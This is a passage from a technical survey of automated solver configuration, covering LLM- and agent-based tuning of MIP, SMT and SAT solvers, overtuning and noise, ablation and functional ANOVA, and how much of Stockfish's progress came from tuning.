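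On the item placement problems, random search rather than APEC had the highest speedup, 1.02 against 1.01. Speedup is a poor measure here, because almost every run reached the time limit under any settings. APEC left a much smaller gap, 18.7% against 28.2% for random search.

The speedups are probably somewhat too high for all four tuners, because each candidate ran only once and nobody reran the best one. A speedup of 1.58 saves 37% of the time of a default run, so recovering the time spent on a full-budget search takes about 27 further problems of the same kind, provided that the settings speed those up as much.

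Some of APEC's explanations are plausible but wrong. Experts checked 60 explanations against the logs, which supported 45, contradicted nine and were inconclusive for six. In one case, the agent attributed a faster run to a drop in the time spent per node, when that time had actually increased.

### What the model knows

*Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made a more even comparison. Its tuner, LDST, also gives a language model a summary of each log, and the model then changes a few settings of the best configuration so far. SMAC3, random search and a third optimizer, RBFOpt, tuned the same 45 SCIP parameters as LDST and also had 50 runs per instance.

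LDST also gets more information from runs that reach the time limit, which are a problem for every configurator. It estimates the final size of the search tree from the progress recorded in the log, then estimates the remaining time by multiplying the number of remaining nodes by the recent time per node. For example, if a run stops at 600 seconds after 40,000 nodes, the estimated tree size is 100,000 nodes, and each node has lately taken 0.01 seconds, then LDST scores the run as 1,200 seconds. In a test on 34 pairs of configurations, this estimate ordered 26 pairs correctly, compared with 17 for a measure based on the primal-dual integral.

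On instances that SCIP solves within ten minutes with its default settings, LDST's best configurations took an average of 10.5 seconds, compared with 17.1 to 17.9 seconds for those of the other three tuners. On instances where the default settings find a solution but don't prove it optimal, LDST left a gap of 4.9%, compared with 10.0% to 10.8% for the others. None of the tuners made much difference on the 48 hardest instances, where the default settings find no solution.

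You et al. also tested which information the model needs. The table gives the estimated solving time of the best configuration after 30 proposals, as a fraction of the default's.

| Information given to the model | Time relative to default |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.31 |
| No record of earlier trials | 0.34 |
| No information from the logs | 0.36 |
| Numbers in place of parameter names and defaults | 0.52 |

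Random search reached 0.52 after 50 proposals, so the language model was not a remarkable optimizer without the parameter names, even though it still had the logs and all earlier results. Most of its advantage came from prior information about what the parameters do.

### Nine weeks on an SMT solver

GRIMIP, APEC and LDST tune mainly for single instances. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, used agents for workload tuning on a much larger scale. They tuned cvc5, which Grackle also tunes. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, an extended form of SAT solver. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, took turns proposing a few changes to cvc5's 494 options. Each agent started its turn in a fresh session and read the documentation, the source code and the records of earlier experiments. A fixed program then ran the new settings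 on thousands of training problems and kept a change only if cvc5 found more solutions within 24 seconds and a checker accepted them. The program made this decision separately for each of 13 problem categories.

The agents made 4,545 proposals in about nine weeks, and the final settings changed 78 options. On competition problems that the agents had not used for tuning, the number solved rose by an average of 7.8% for 2026 and 6.8% for 2025. The largest absolute gain in 2026 was in nonlinear integer arithmetic, where the number solved rose from 481 to 640. In nonlinear real arithmetic, it fell from 556 to 504. These figures compare runs on the team's own machines with official competition records, so hardware may account for part of any small difference.

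Much of the improvement came from making better use of methods that cvc5 already had. The solver tries several strategies in turn, and for nonlinear integer arithmetic its schedule could give the first one 420 seconds. That suits the competition's limit of 1,200 seconds but leaves the other strategies no time if the limit is 24. When Wang and colleagues ran the original schedule on 20 problems that the tuned version could solve, it solved one. Running five strategies in parallel solved 12. In linear integer arithmetic, one strategy included an option that prevented cvc5 from outputting a solution, so it had to fall back on another strategy every time. An ordinary configurator could have found these fixes, since they only change options. Wang and colleagues did not run one for comparison, so it is unclear how much reading the source code helped.

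The agents also wasted much effort on noise. Of the 57 changes accepted in the third and last phase, 31 raised the count by only one problem, while repeated runs of identical floating-point settings differed by up to four. Only one of the 57 passed a simple test for statistical significance. In one session, an agent worked out that the record it was trying to beat was the luckiest of ten equivalent runs, but it was not allowed to change the acceptance rule. For floating-point problems, the search continued for 1,361 rounds after its last success.

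### Rewriting the heuristics

SATenstein, a forerunner of searching over code, was a 2009 solver that ParamILS assembled by choosing among parts people had written for earlier solvers. In *AutoSAT* (2024), a language model writes new code. It starts with a simple clause-learning solver whose heuristics are separate functions, and rewrites those functions for a given type of problem. The resulting solvers were competitive with MiniSat overall and beat Kissat on several datasets.

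*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* describes AutoModSAT, which develops this approach further. Kissat's source code is too long and too entangled for the model to edit safely, so AutoModSAT's developers wrote a new solver, ModSAT, with seven replaceable functions. For each dataset, AutoModSAT first selects the functions worth changing. It then makes a total of 50 requests to DeepSeek-V3 for new versions, runs those that work, and keeps the best.

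On 11 datasets, the rewritten solvers had PAR-2 scores about 40% lower than the original ModSAT and 30% lower than ModSAT with settings tuned by SMAC3. They also beat tuned versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL on eight of the 11. But SMAC3 had only 50 trials, the same as the language model, whereas SMAC had two days per workload in the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge. Fifty trials are enough for a language model already trained on text about techniques such as restarts, but they give SMAC3 little data.

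Even this small budget was enough for SMAC3 to win easily on Zamkeller, a set of combinatorial puzzles on which Kissat does badly with its default settings. Most of the gain from tuning came from turning off two switches that control simplification. AutoModSAT could not turn them off because they were not among its seven functions. When its developers did so by hand, AutoModSAT improved but remained far behind the tuned Kissat.

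The generated code mostly contains variations on familiar ideas. One new restart rule keeps a fast-reacting and a slow-reacting running average of how complex recent learned clauses are. The solver restarts fully if the fast average exceeds the slow one by more than 20%, and partially if it is only slightly higher. The SAT solver Glucose had long used a similar comparison. The model also chose the constants, which the developers warn have no particular justification.

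*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) mentions two systems, the closed-source SATLUTION and AE-Kissat-MAB, that use language models to improve existing solver code directly instead of starting from a simplified solver. AE-Kissat-MAB, a general-purpose solver, won the 2025 SAT Competition, which shows that language models can improve solvers for general use as well as those specialized for one workload. But it was not the best on every family of formulas. When Green and colleagues compared the last four competition winners on 189 families, AE-Kissat-MAB was the best choice for 31% of them and the 2024 version of Kissat for 32%.

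### A separate solver for every family

In their own experiment, from September 2026, Green and colleagues asked a coding agent to write a new SAT solver from scratch for each of the 189 families of formulas. A family is a set of formulas with the same origin, such as one verification tool or one type of puzzle, and each solver had to work only on its own family. Together, the families contain 31,809 formulas from more than 20 years of competitions.

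The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 80% of a family's formulas. Its instructions were to work out what problem the formulas encode and solve that problem directly. It had two hours of working time and no internet access, and it could submit a version for testing up to ten times, with a limit of 600 seconds per formula. A server also ran each version on the other 20% of the formulas, but the agent never saw those results.

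Some of the solvers bear little resemblance to Kissat. One specializes in a family of formulas that encode whether a certain number of rooks can be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Each formula is a long list of clauses about numbered variables. The solver detects the chessboard in the clauses, finds that there are more rooks than rows, and reports that no solution exists. Other specialized solvers use Gaussian elimination on parity constraints, which clause learning can need an exponential number of steps to solve.

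A program like this could easily be wrong, but SAT answers are easy to check. If the solver finds a solution, a checker substitutes it into the formula. If the solver reports that there is no solution, it must supply a proof that a formally verified program can check. When Green and colleagues also ran the specialists on each other's families, the checkers caught one real error, in a solver for circuit routing that lost a minus sign if it fell at the end of a block of input.

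The table compares the specialists with the best of the four competition winners for each family, using PAR-2 on formulas the agent had not seen.

| | Without checking time | With checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean gain | 12.0× | 5.0× |
| Families where the specialist was faster | 121 of 189 | 121 of 189 |
| Families with a gain of at least 100× | 27% | 14% |

Much of the average comes from a minority of families, the 32 where the gain was over 1,000× before checking. Without them, the mean would be below 5×. The competition winners were also not tuned for each family, so a configurator might have matched part of the gain. Tuning alone can improve Kissat a great deal on a family that its defaults don't suit, as the Zamkeller puzzles show.

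For 68 families, the specialist was no faster than the best existing solver. It was usually not much slower, and its score was more than ten times worse for only two families. In the worst family, a set of graph problems, one formula had its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. That formula happened to be in the unseen 20%, and the solver could not recognize it. Without it, the specialist would have been 14 times faster than the baseline. In another family, a 917-fold gain became a loss once proof-checking time was included, because the agent had found a quick way to write proofs that take very long to check.

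Green and colleagues also put specialists into five real systems. In two that check whether circuits are equivalent, the specialists beat the built-in methods on new circuits, even with checking. However, in one of the two, the specialist supported only half of the new cases. In a tool that verifies C programs, new problems took more than twice as long as with the built-in solvers, and about nine times as long with checking. Systems like these five often call the solver in ways that the specialists do not support, and many do not have it produce proofs.

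Green and colleagues also combined over a hundred of their specialized prototypes into a general-purpose solver, which they report won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition. The overall winner was Satsuma-iter+Kissat. Like Hydra-MIP's portfolio, the combined solver brings results for separate workloads into one program that everyone can use. Its advantage may be smaller on formulas from new applications, since the formula families all come from past competitions.

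### What the searches cost

Producing a specialist took an average of an hour and a half and cost an average of 37 dollars, 91% of which went to the language model. The gains of 5× and 12× cost about 111 dollars per family, because Green and colleagues ran three agents for each family, one per proof format, and kept the solver that did best on the training formulas. A single run achieved an average gain of 4.4×.

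| Search | Result | Computing time | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParamILS on CPLEX (2010) | settings for one workload | 20 processor days | none |
| LDST on SCIP | settings for one instance | at most 8.5 hours | about $1.50 |
| Agents on cvc5 | settings for 13 categories | about 11 processor years | – |
| Specialist SAT solver | a new program for one family | about 3 processor days | about $34 |

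At an assumed five cents per processor hour, the 20 processor days for CPLEX would cost 24 dollars today. Writing a new solver therefore costs about as much as a thorough parameter search, but the money goes to the language model instead of solver runs. For LDST, the model fee of three cents per proposal is small compared with the cost of the runs it saves, at least on hard instances. The cvc5 campaign is the exception, because its computing time would cost nearly 5,000 dollars at the same hourly price, before any model fees.

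As with ordinary tuning, writing a specialist solver is worthwhile only if there are enough problems to solve. Green and colleagues simulated users with different numbers of formulas and processors, and included the time needed to write the specialist. With more than 2,000 formulas, writing one was the best choice for most families of formulas. For small workloads, running an existing solver straight away was usually better.

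### Tuning or invention

The agent writes a specialist much as a configurator searches for settings. It proposes a candidate, a server runs it on training instances with a captime, and the candidate with the best PAR-2 score is selected. But the candidates are not limited to a list of parameters, so this is not tuning in the usual sense.

Whether this counts as invention is unclear. Green and colleagues examined all 567 solvers, one for each family and proof format, and concluded that the agents had combined known methods without developing new algorithms. Clause learning appears in 57.5% of the solvers, though only 16.2% rely on it alone. In 60.7%, the solver builds a solution or a proof directly from the structure of the problem. Language models did most of this classification, which covered nearly 500,000 lines of code, and may have missed an original technique. Still, counting rooks and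 eliminating variables from equations are old techniques, and the agents recognized which one fits a long list of clauses. People who did the same by hand, for example by adding Gaussian elimination to a clause-learning solver, published it as research.

One practical test for separating tuning from writing new code is whether a configurator could have found the same improvement among the program's existing settings. A configurator did find the Zamkeller improvement, and one could have found the cvc5 improvements, even if the agents found some of them by reading source code. A configurator could not have produced the rook solver, because no combination of Kissat's options makes it count rooks. AutoModSAT's restart rule falls in between, because the rule is new code but its 20% threshold is a parameter that could be tuned, though nobody has done so yet.

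Even when a language model changes only settings, its search depends on ideas in a way that ParamILS's did not. LDST lost most of its advantage when the parameters had numbers instead of names, because the names convey what the people who designed and documented the solver understood about it. The tuning share counts all of LDST's gains and none of the rook solver's, so it could fall as developers turn from settings to code, even while automated search produces more of the improvement.

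## Why tuned settings lose part of their gain on new problems

A configurator scores each configuration on a limited number of runs, and the one it returns usually does worse on new problems than it did during tuning. The tuning instances may not resemble the new ones, the chosen configuration may have scored well by chance, the solver's running times may be erratic, or the conditions may have changed.

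### Too few instances

Overtuning is a gain on the tuning instances that shrinks or vanishes on new ones. In the ParamILS study, Hutter and colleagues gave a simple random search up to 50 hours to tune SAPS, Spear and CPLEX on 100 instances at a time, then checked the results on 1,000 new ones. On quasigroup problems, whose difficulty varies widely, running times were clearly worse on new instances than on the tuning instances. The difference was much smaller for graph colouring and auctions. When the search used a single instance, it typically ended with settings worse than the defaults on new instances.

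A longer search can widen the gap between performance on the training problems and on new ones, as happened when ParamILS tuned CPLEX for shift scheduling on only 50 instances. More computing doesn't guarantee an improvement over the defaults. In *Algorithm Configuration Landscapes*, Pushak and Hoos ran SMAC 25 times for two days each to tune the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat for hardware verification problems. The configuration with the best training score was 3% worse than the default on new instances.

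The risk of losing the gain depends on how similar the instances are. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, compared how configurations rank on training and test instances. For Clasp on chessboard placement problems, the rank correlation was 0.99, where 1 means the same order on both sets. For tuned configurations of Lingeling on a mixture of industrial formulas, it was only 0.15. That mixture was split so that the formulas reference solvers could not finish went into the test set, which left only easier ones for tuning.

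Researchers have measured overtuning most thoroughly in machine learning, where the settings of a learning method are called hyperparameters. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed the records of seven large studies. They compared the final configuration with the best incumbent the search had held along the way, using errors on new data:

relative overtuning = (final error − lowest error of any incumbent) / (first error − lowest error of any incumbent).

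If the first configuration has an error of 20%, a later incumbent reaches 15% and the search ends at 16%, the search has lost 1 of the 5 percentage points it gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the final configuration is worse than the first. Schneider and colleagues excluded the 38.5% of searches that never improved noticeably on new data. Of the rest, about 60% had no overtuning and about 10% had a value above 1.

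In one of the seven studies, each search tried 500 configurations. According to the fitted model, the odds of overtuning more than doubled over about the first 380 configurations and then levelled off. Using 5,000 data points instead of 500 roughly halved the odds. Stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because it also prevents the search from finding configurations that really are better. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) adds that overtuning may become visible only after many configurations have been tried, and identifies no generally accepted remedy.

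### The luckiest of many candidates

Even with perfectly representative instances and many runs per configuration, the best score in a search makes its configuration look better than it is. Suppose 100 configurations are equally good, and each takes 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100 seconds from run to run. After 100 runs each, their measured averages follow a bell curve centered on 100 seconds, with a standard error of 10 seconds. The lowest of these averages is about 2.5 standard errors below 100, so the winning configuration appears to take about 75 seconds but still averages 100 on new instances.

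With 10,000 equally good configurations, the winner would seem to take about 61 seconds, so a larger search increases the false gain. Quadrupling the number of runs per configuration halves that false gain.

In practice, some configurations really are better than others. If the true averages of the 100 configurations have a standard deviation of 5 seconds and the measurement error is still 10 seconds, the winner's measured average is about 72 seconds, but its true average is about 94. The real share of the apparent gain is 5² / (5² + 10²), or one fifth.

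The same arithmetic applies to chess. If 100 equally strong versions of an engine each play 10,000 games against the same opponent, the best will seem almost 5 Elo stronger than the average, which is more than most Stockfish tunes gain. This is why Stockfish's confirmation tests use new games.

Eggensperger and colleagues isolated the effect of luck by tuning SAPS on a single formula and changing only the random seeds between tuning and testing. With one fixed seed, SMAC quickly found a configuration that did extremely well on that seed but poorly on 1,000 new ones. With 10 or 100 fixed seeds, the search was slower, but the results carried over better to new seeds. SMAC's normal procedure, which tests promising configurations on more seeds, was fast and the most reliable.

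### Erratic running times in integer programming

This problem is worse for MIP solvers because their running times depend heavily on the random seed and the order of a model's rows. In the example from Gurobi's manual, the fastest of three seeds with the default settings was 1.3 times faster than the average of the three. Someone who kept only that seed's result would seem to have sped up the solver without changing any settings.

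The best of the tuning tool's 36 candidates averaged 0.76 seconds over three seeds, compared with 1.05 seconds for the default. The spread of the default's times suggests that a three-seed average has a standard error of about 0.18 seconds. If none of the 36 candidates had made any difference, the best would still have averaged about 0.68 seconds by chance. The whole improvement could therefore be luck, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

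Large test sets don't remove the noise entirely. Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, measured how CPLEX's score on 1,000 wildlife corridor problems changed as they altered one parameter after another. The PAR-10 score jumped from 5.8 to 8.7 seconds after one change, stayed there for six more changes, and then dropped back to 5.6. PAR-10 counts a timeout as ten times the time limit, which was 300 seconds here, so one timeout adds about 3 seconds to the average over 1,000 instances. A single instance running just over the limit would explain the jump and make one configuration look 50% slower than another.

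Older versions of CPLEX always used the same seed, which hid the problem. Pushak and Hoos instead treated CPLEX as a randomized solver and ran every configuration ten times per instance.

### When conditions change

Settings that fit the tuning instances well can also fail on a different type of problem. Fawcett and Hoos tuned LPG, a program that plans sequences of actions, separately for three types of planning problem and ran each configuration on all three. The table gives PAR-10 in seconds, where 3,000 would mean that LPG solved nothing.

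| Configuration | Depots | Satellite | Zenotravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 38.1 | 17.9 | 29.4 |
| Tuned for depots | 0.66 | 7.6 | 1,028 |
| Tuned for satellite | 2,644 | 5.8 | 2,479 |
| Tuned for zenotravel | 2,808 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

The configurations tuned for depots and zenotravel also beat the default on satellite problems, but every other transfer went very badly. Tuning for a particular workload gives up the default's main advantage, which is that it rarely fails badly.

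Hardware matters too, because fast SAT solvers depend heavily on the processor's cache. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three solvers for the same circuit problems, once on Amazon's cloud servers and once on a university cluster.

| Solver | Cloud, PAR-10 | Cluster, PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Minisat-HACK-999ED | 187 | 205 |
| Clasp | 215 | 193 |
| Lingeling | 231 | 208 |

The best solver on the cloud servers came second on the cluster. When the team moved the cloud-tuned configurations to the cluster, Minisat-HACK-999ED came last. These differences are small, and the team warns that the exact numbers could change if the experiment were repeated. Much smaller changes can also affect running times. In an old version of the program that contains SAPS, giving the instance file's full path instead of a relative one changed running times by up to 20%, because the path's length affected how data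 was arranged in memory.

In chess, the gain from tuning can depend on the time control, as with Stockfish's 2023 search tune; on the program version, as with iCE's refitted weights; and on the opponent, as with Slow Chess's matches against its own older versions.

### Ablation: which changes mattered

A configurator often changes dozens of parameters, some of them without improving performance. Ablation moves from the default to the tuned configuration one parameter at a time to find which changes produced the gain.

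1. List the parameters whose values differ between the two configurations.
2. Starting from the default, try each listed parameter at its tuned value, with everything else unchanged.
3. Keep the change that gives the best score and remove that parameter from the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new configuration until the list is empty.

With 25 differing parameters and 1,000 instances, this takes 325,000 solver runs, or 112 processor days at 30 seconds per run. Fawcett and Hoos therefore race the candidates in each round and drop those that are significantly worse. For CPLEX, this cut the processor time from 32 days to less than five. The table gives PAR-10 in seconds on new instances.

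| Solver and workload | Parameters changed | Default | After one change | After three changes | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear, software verification | 21 | 570 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| CPLEX, wildlife corridors | 20 | 472 | 63 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| LPG, depots | 22 | 38.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.66 |
| LPG, satellite | 35 | 17.9 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| LPG, zenotravel | 33 | 29.4 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

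Almost all of Spear's gain came from the rule that picks the next variable. Fawcett and Hoos conclude that one to four parameters account for more than 95% of the gain in all five cases. The LPG rows seem to contradict this because one of LPG's important parameters has no effect until another one changes, so ablation reaches it late. Fawcett and Hoos also ran ablation backwards from the tuned configuration, which can reveal such pairs sooner.

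Measuring each change by its share of the seconds saved overstates the effect of the first one. In CPLEX, the first change, to one type of cut, accounts for 88% of the seconds saved but made the solver only 7.5 times faster, while the full set of changes made it 87 times faster.

Ablation can also help settings transfer to other workloads. The first two changes from the default towards the LPG configuration tuned for satellite problems made LPG six times faster than the default on depots problems, but adding the third made it six times slower than the default. A user who keeps only the most valuable changes may therefore lose less when the workload shifts, though no partial set of changes beat the default on zenotravel problems.

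### Functional ANOVA: which parameters matter overall

Ablation explains the difference between two particular configurations, while functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) estimates how much each parameter matters across the whole configuration space. *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) showed how to compute these estimates quickly from a random forest like the one in SMAC.

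1. Fit the forest to the results of past runs, so that it predicts the running time of any configuration.
2. For each value of a parameter, average the predictions over all possible settings of the other parameters.
3. Calculate the variance of these averages and divide it by the variance of all predictions. The result is the parameter's share.
4. For each pair of parameters, do the same with whatever the two single effects leave unexplained.

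Suppose a solver has two switches, A and B, and the forest predicts these times:

| | B off | B on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 100 s | 60 s | 80 s |
| A on | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Average | 60 s | 40 s | 50 s |

The averages for A lie 30 seconds above and below the overall average, which gives a variance of 30² = 900. Those for B lie 10 seconds above and below it, which gives a variance of 100. The total variance of the four predictions is 1,100, so A's share is 82% and B's is 9%. The remaining 9% comes from the interaction between A and B, since B matters only when A is off.

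Hutter and colleagues applied the method to 16 combinations of solver and workload. Single parameters together explained between 20% and 88% of the variance, and pairs explained up to another 45%. For Spear on hardware verification, one parameter, again the rule for picking variables, explained 87%. On software problems, the best rule was to take variables in the order the formula introduces them, and one of the worst was the reverse order. Spear's developer had not known which order would be better, and the result helped him realize that the encoding of these problems creates the important variables first.

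A parameter that explains a large share of the variance can't necessarily improve on the defaults. In CPLEX on lot sizing problems, single parameters explained 55% of the variance overall but only 5% among configurations better than the default. Most of the 55% came from parameters that greatly harm performance when set badly and are best left at their defaults. This also explains why the two methods can disagree. Six of the ten CPLEX parameters that functional ANOVA rated most important for the wildlife problems kept their default values in the configuration that Fawcett and Hoos analysed.

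### Smoother landscapes than expected

Configurators such as ParamILS and SMAC use search methods designed for landscapes with many separate valleys, where a search can easily get stuck. Pushak and Hoos tested whether tuning problems have such landscapes. They took a well-tuned configuration of each of six solvers, varied one numerical parameter at a time over up to 15 values, and measured the score on an entire set of instances. Including the initial tuning, this took 43.5 processor years.

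In 192 of 193 cases, the results were consistent with a single valley, and even with a convex curve, which gets steadily steeper away from its lowest point. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the curves were nearly flat. Only 18 parameters had a clear effect, and 17 of those passed the test. A curve failed only if there was evidence against a single valley, so noisy measurements made it easier to pass. The curves for individual instances were rougher. For the 18 parameters with a clear effect, an average of 76% of instances were consistent with a single valley, so averaging over many instances apparently smooths out the bumps.

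If the results for a parameter form a single valley, a tuner can compare two values and discard everything on one side. It then needs at most six measurements to find the best of 15 values. Together with the evidence that few parameters matter, this suggests that a tuner could work quickly by searching a handful of parameters separately. When Hutter and colleagues restricted SMAC to 10 of CPLEX's 76 parameters, it did well and often found good settings faster. But they had picked the ten using data from a full search, so this approach saves time only if someone has already done that search.

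This approach could fail for several reasons. Pushak and Hoos did not study interactions between parameters or choices between heuristics, and they looked only near good configurations. Doerr, Dreo and Kerschke (2019) also cite known examples where a tiny parameter change makes performance exponentially worse.

Few settings may beat the default, even when similar settings give similar runtimes. In *Exploring effects of parameter configurations on runtime, using mathematical solvers*, Eggenschwiler, Barry and Schumann tested all 1,296 combinations of six CPLEX parameters, mostly choices between strategies, on three models from energy research. On one model 94 combinations beat the default, on another 143, and on the third 432, though the best of those 432 cut runtime by just 0.22%. No combination beat the default on all three models. On one model, 39 combinations had not finished after a week.

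### Fair tests and equal tuning

The basic safeguard is to set aside test instances that play no part in tuning. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend several independent tuning runs, because a single run can be unlucky, and keeping the configuration with the best training score. Only that configuration should then be run on the test set, since picking the best of several there would again favor one that happened to suit those instances. About 50 tuning instances may be enough if they are very similar, but a mixed workload needs at least 300 and preferably more than 1,000. The random seed should never be tuned.

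The configurator also has to check the solver's answers. In 2012, an attempt to tune Glucose soon produced settings that appeared to give record performance on industrial formulas because they triggered a bug. The bug made Glucose report some satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable.

Comparisons between methods should also give every competitor the same tuning effort. Developers usually adjust a new method until it works well on their benchmark and run the older ones with default settings. Hutter and colleagues warned in the ParamILS paper that a method may then win because it was tuned more successfully rather than because it is the better algorithm.

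The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge gives the clearest numbers because it tested every solver with both default and tuned settings. The table shows how the comparison between Lingeling and Clasp depends on which solver is tuned, using the challenge's 2014 results on 1,053 crafted formulas.

| Tuned solvers | Lingeling, unsolved | Clasp, unsolved | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 115 | 211 | Lingeling |
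| Lingeling only | 109 | 211 | Lingeling |
| Clasp only | 115 | 102 | Clasp |
| Both | 109 | 102 | Clasp |

A paper that introduced Lingeling and tuned only that solver would have reported that it failed on about half as many formulas as Clasp. When both are tuned equally, Clasp does better. The reversal was even more extreme on satisfiable random formulas, where a tuned CSCCSat2014 failed on 8, compared with 284 for an untuned ProbSAT and 4 for a tuned one. To measure what a new idea contributes, researchers would therefore have to tune the program with and without it, using the same budget. Unequal tuning also weakens the evidence for the MindOpt Adapter's lead over other MIP solvers.

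Tuners given the same time budget do not always get the same computing time. In a 2015 comparison of SMAC with GGA++, a successor of GGA, the script that ran solvers for SMAC failed to stop them at the captime. These runs continued in the background, sometimes for days, and slowed the machine on which SMAC was measuring running times. Because of a typing error, the script also recorded every successful run on an unsatisfiable formula as a timeout, and about half the formulas were unsatisfiable. GGA++ stopped its runs directly and had neither problem. When Eggensperger and colleagues reproduced the first bug on five machines, only one finished its two-day tuning runs on time. Three were still frozen a day later, and the researchers could not reach the fifth.

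## How much of Stockfish's progress came from tuning

Stockfish has gained about 950 Elo since its first version. *PAWN* (2026) gives ratings of 2747 for the original and 3692 for Stockfish 18, so the original would score less than half a point in 100 games against it. The developers have used automated tuning for most of that time, and since 2013 they have tested their changes in public. Even so, nobody can simply add up the gains from tuning, because the value of tuning and the value of new code depend on each other.

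### Four versions of one engine

Measuring the tuning share of a release takes four versions of the engine: the old code and the new code, each with and without retuning. Both codes must get the same tuner and the same number of tuning games. Suppose the four versions have these ratings:

| | Not retuned | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 0 | 20 |
| New code | 30 | 60 |

The release gained 60 points in total. Tuning accounts for 20 of them if it is added before the new code in the calculation, and 30 if it is added after. The new code accounts for the rest, so tuning's share is either a third or a half, depending on the order.

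Tuning alone is worth 20 points and new code alone is worth 30, but together they are worth 60. The extra 10 points appear only when the engine has both the new code and settings chosen for it. For example, a new pruning rule may do little with the old margins, and the best new margins may be useless without the rule. No measurement can determine how to divide those 10 points between tuning and new code. Splitting them evenly gives tuning 25 of the 60 points, or 42%, but an even split is only a convention. The combined gain can also be smaller than the sum of the separate gains, for instance if the new code makes a badly set parameter irrelevant.

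Both of the original figures are useful. The developers would have gained 20 points by tuning the old code and changing nothing else, which a historian of the engine might want to know. The new release would lose 30 points if it went back to untuned settings, which might be more useful to a developer deciding whether to keep tuning.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on Stockfish, although it would not take long on Fishtest. Two tunes of 60,000 games and three matches of 67,000 games come to 321,000 games. At three minutes per game, that is almost two years of work for one processor core, but Fishtest can draw on tens of thousands of cores, according to Stockfish's release notes for version 16. With 10,000 of them, the experiment would take less than two hours. Even a much more thorough tune would be practical.

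Deciding what "not retuned" means for new code is harder, because a new rule's parameters have no earlier values to use as a baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly affect how much of a gain is attributed to tuning. *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010) kept the code and evaluation of the chess program Falcon fixed and used a genetic algorithm to evolve its search parameters from random values. The parameters took up 70 bits, allowing about 10²¹ configurations. Over 50 generations, the number of test positions solved rose from 488 to 547, and the best evolved version outperformed Crafty, which had competed in many computer world championships. Measured from random values, this whole gain came from tuning. But developers don't start from random values, and if the baseline is a good player's first guess, part of the same gain is due to that player.

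### Retuning after a new network

Large changes to Stockfish have left much room for improvement through tuning. The engine's first neural network arrived on 6 August 2020. Four days later, Unai Corzo adjusted a number of search parameters (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200810-1717*), and the new values passed their short test after only 3,376 games. A test with those limits stops that early only if the new version leads by about 13 Elo. The search tune by bmc4 six months later gained less than 1 Elo in its short test. Stopping early exaggerates the gain, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. The old values had suited the old evaluation and no longer suited the engine once it used the network.

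The same thing happened on a smaller scale in November 2025, when Daniel Monroe retuned the search after Stockfish switched to a new network design. The figures below are calculated from the wins and losses in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025).

| Test | Gain (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Short | −0.3 |
| Long | +2.6 |
| Very long | +4.0 |
| Very long, several threads | +7.2 |

The values formally failed the short test, but Monroe submitted them because the gain grew with thinking time. The gain counts toward tuning if the calculation adds the new network first, and toward the network if it adds tuning first, because nobody would have chosen these values for the old network.

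For some time after 2020, users could still run Stockfish with only its old, hand-written evaluation, but this mode was losing strength. In the forum thread *Stockfish classical going downhill now*, Manuel Rivera pointed out that developers tested changes to the old evaluation only in the default mode, where it scored just the positions that the neural network did not. Changes that helped the combination could therefore weaken the old evaluation when it had to score every position.

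### The closest thing to a breakdown

Nobody seems to have published the breakdown needed to calculate tuning's share of Stockfish's progress over its whole history, which would separate the gains from automated tuning, hand-set values, new search rules, new networks and faster code. Stockfish's release notes usually give one figure and several causes. Version 16 gained up to 50 Elo over version 15, for example, and the notes attribute this to a new network architecture, a better implementation and "refined parameterization" without dividing the points among them.

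The closest thing to an answer is a forum thread, *Why is SF6 so much stronger?*, in which a user named Carl asked why Stockfish 6 had improved so much on the previous version. Gary Linscott, who had set up the testing system Fishtest and knew its records well, replied that around 40 changes had affected strength, each worth roughly 1 Elo. Carl wanted to know how the gains were distributed, and others told him to look through the records himself.

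He spent an hour on this analysis. He picked the four largest jumps in a graph of the engine's strength, worth 9, 7, 5 and 5 Elo, together about half of the release's gain. For each jump, he listed the patches that had passed their tests in the fewest games, since a large gain takes fewer games to confirm. The 12 changes on his list fall into four groups.

| Type | Number | Changes |
|---|---|---|
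| Only values changed | 4 | trapped rook penalty, outpost bonus, pawn storm bonus, king safety |
| New or altered evaluation terms | 4 | bonus for knights and bishops that attack pieces, bonus for a king that threatens pawns, king safety without queens, a bonus for every threat instead of only the largest |
| Altered search | 3 | two changes to search reductions, a more optimistic search window |
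| Less repeated work | 1 | one table lookup per position instead of two |

Four of the 12 changes only adjusted values, and two of those look like a person's guesses. One doubled a bonus in the middlegame and halved it in the endgame, and the other halved a bonus for blocked pawns at the edge of the board. An automated tuner may have produced the other two, which adjusted the trapped rook penalty and king safety. If all the changes were worth about the same, automated tuning contributed at most a sixth of these gains. This estimate is very rough, because Carl called himself a newcomer and read the jumps off a graph by eye.

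### A small sample of changes

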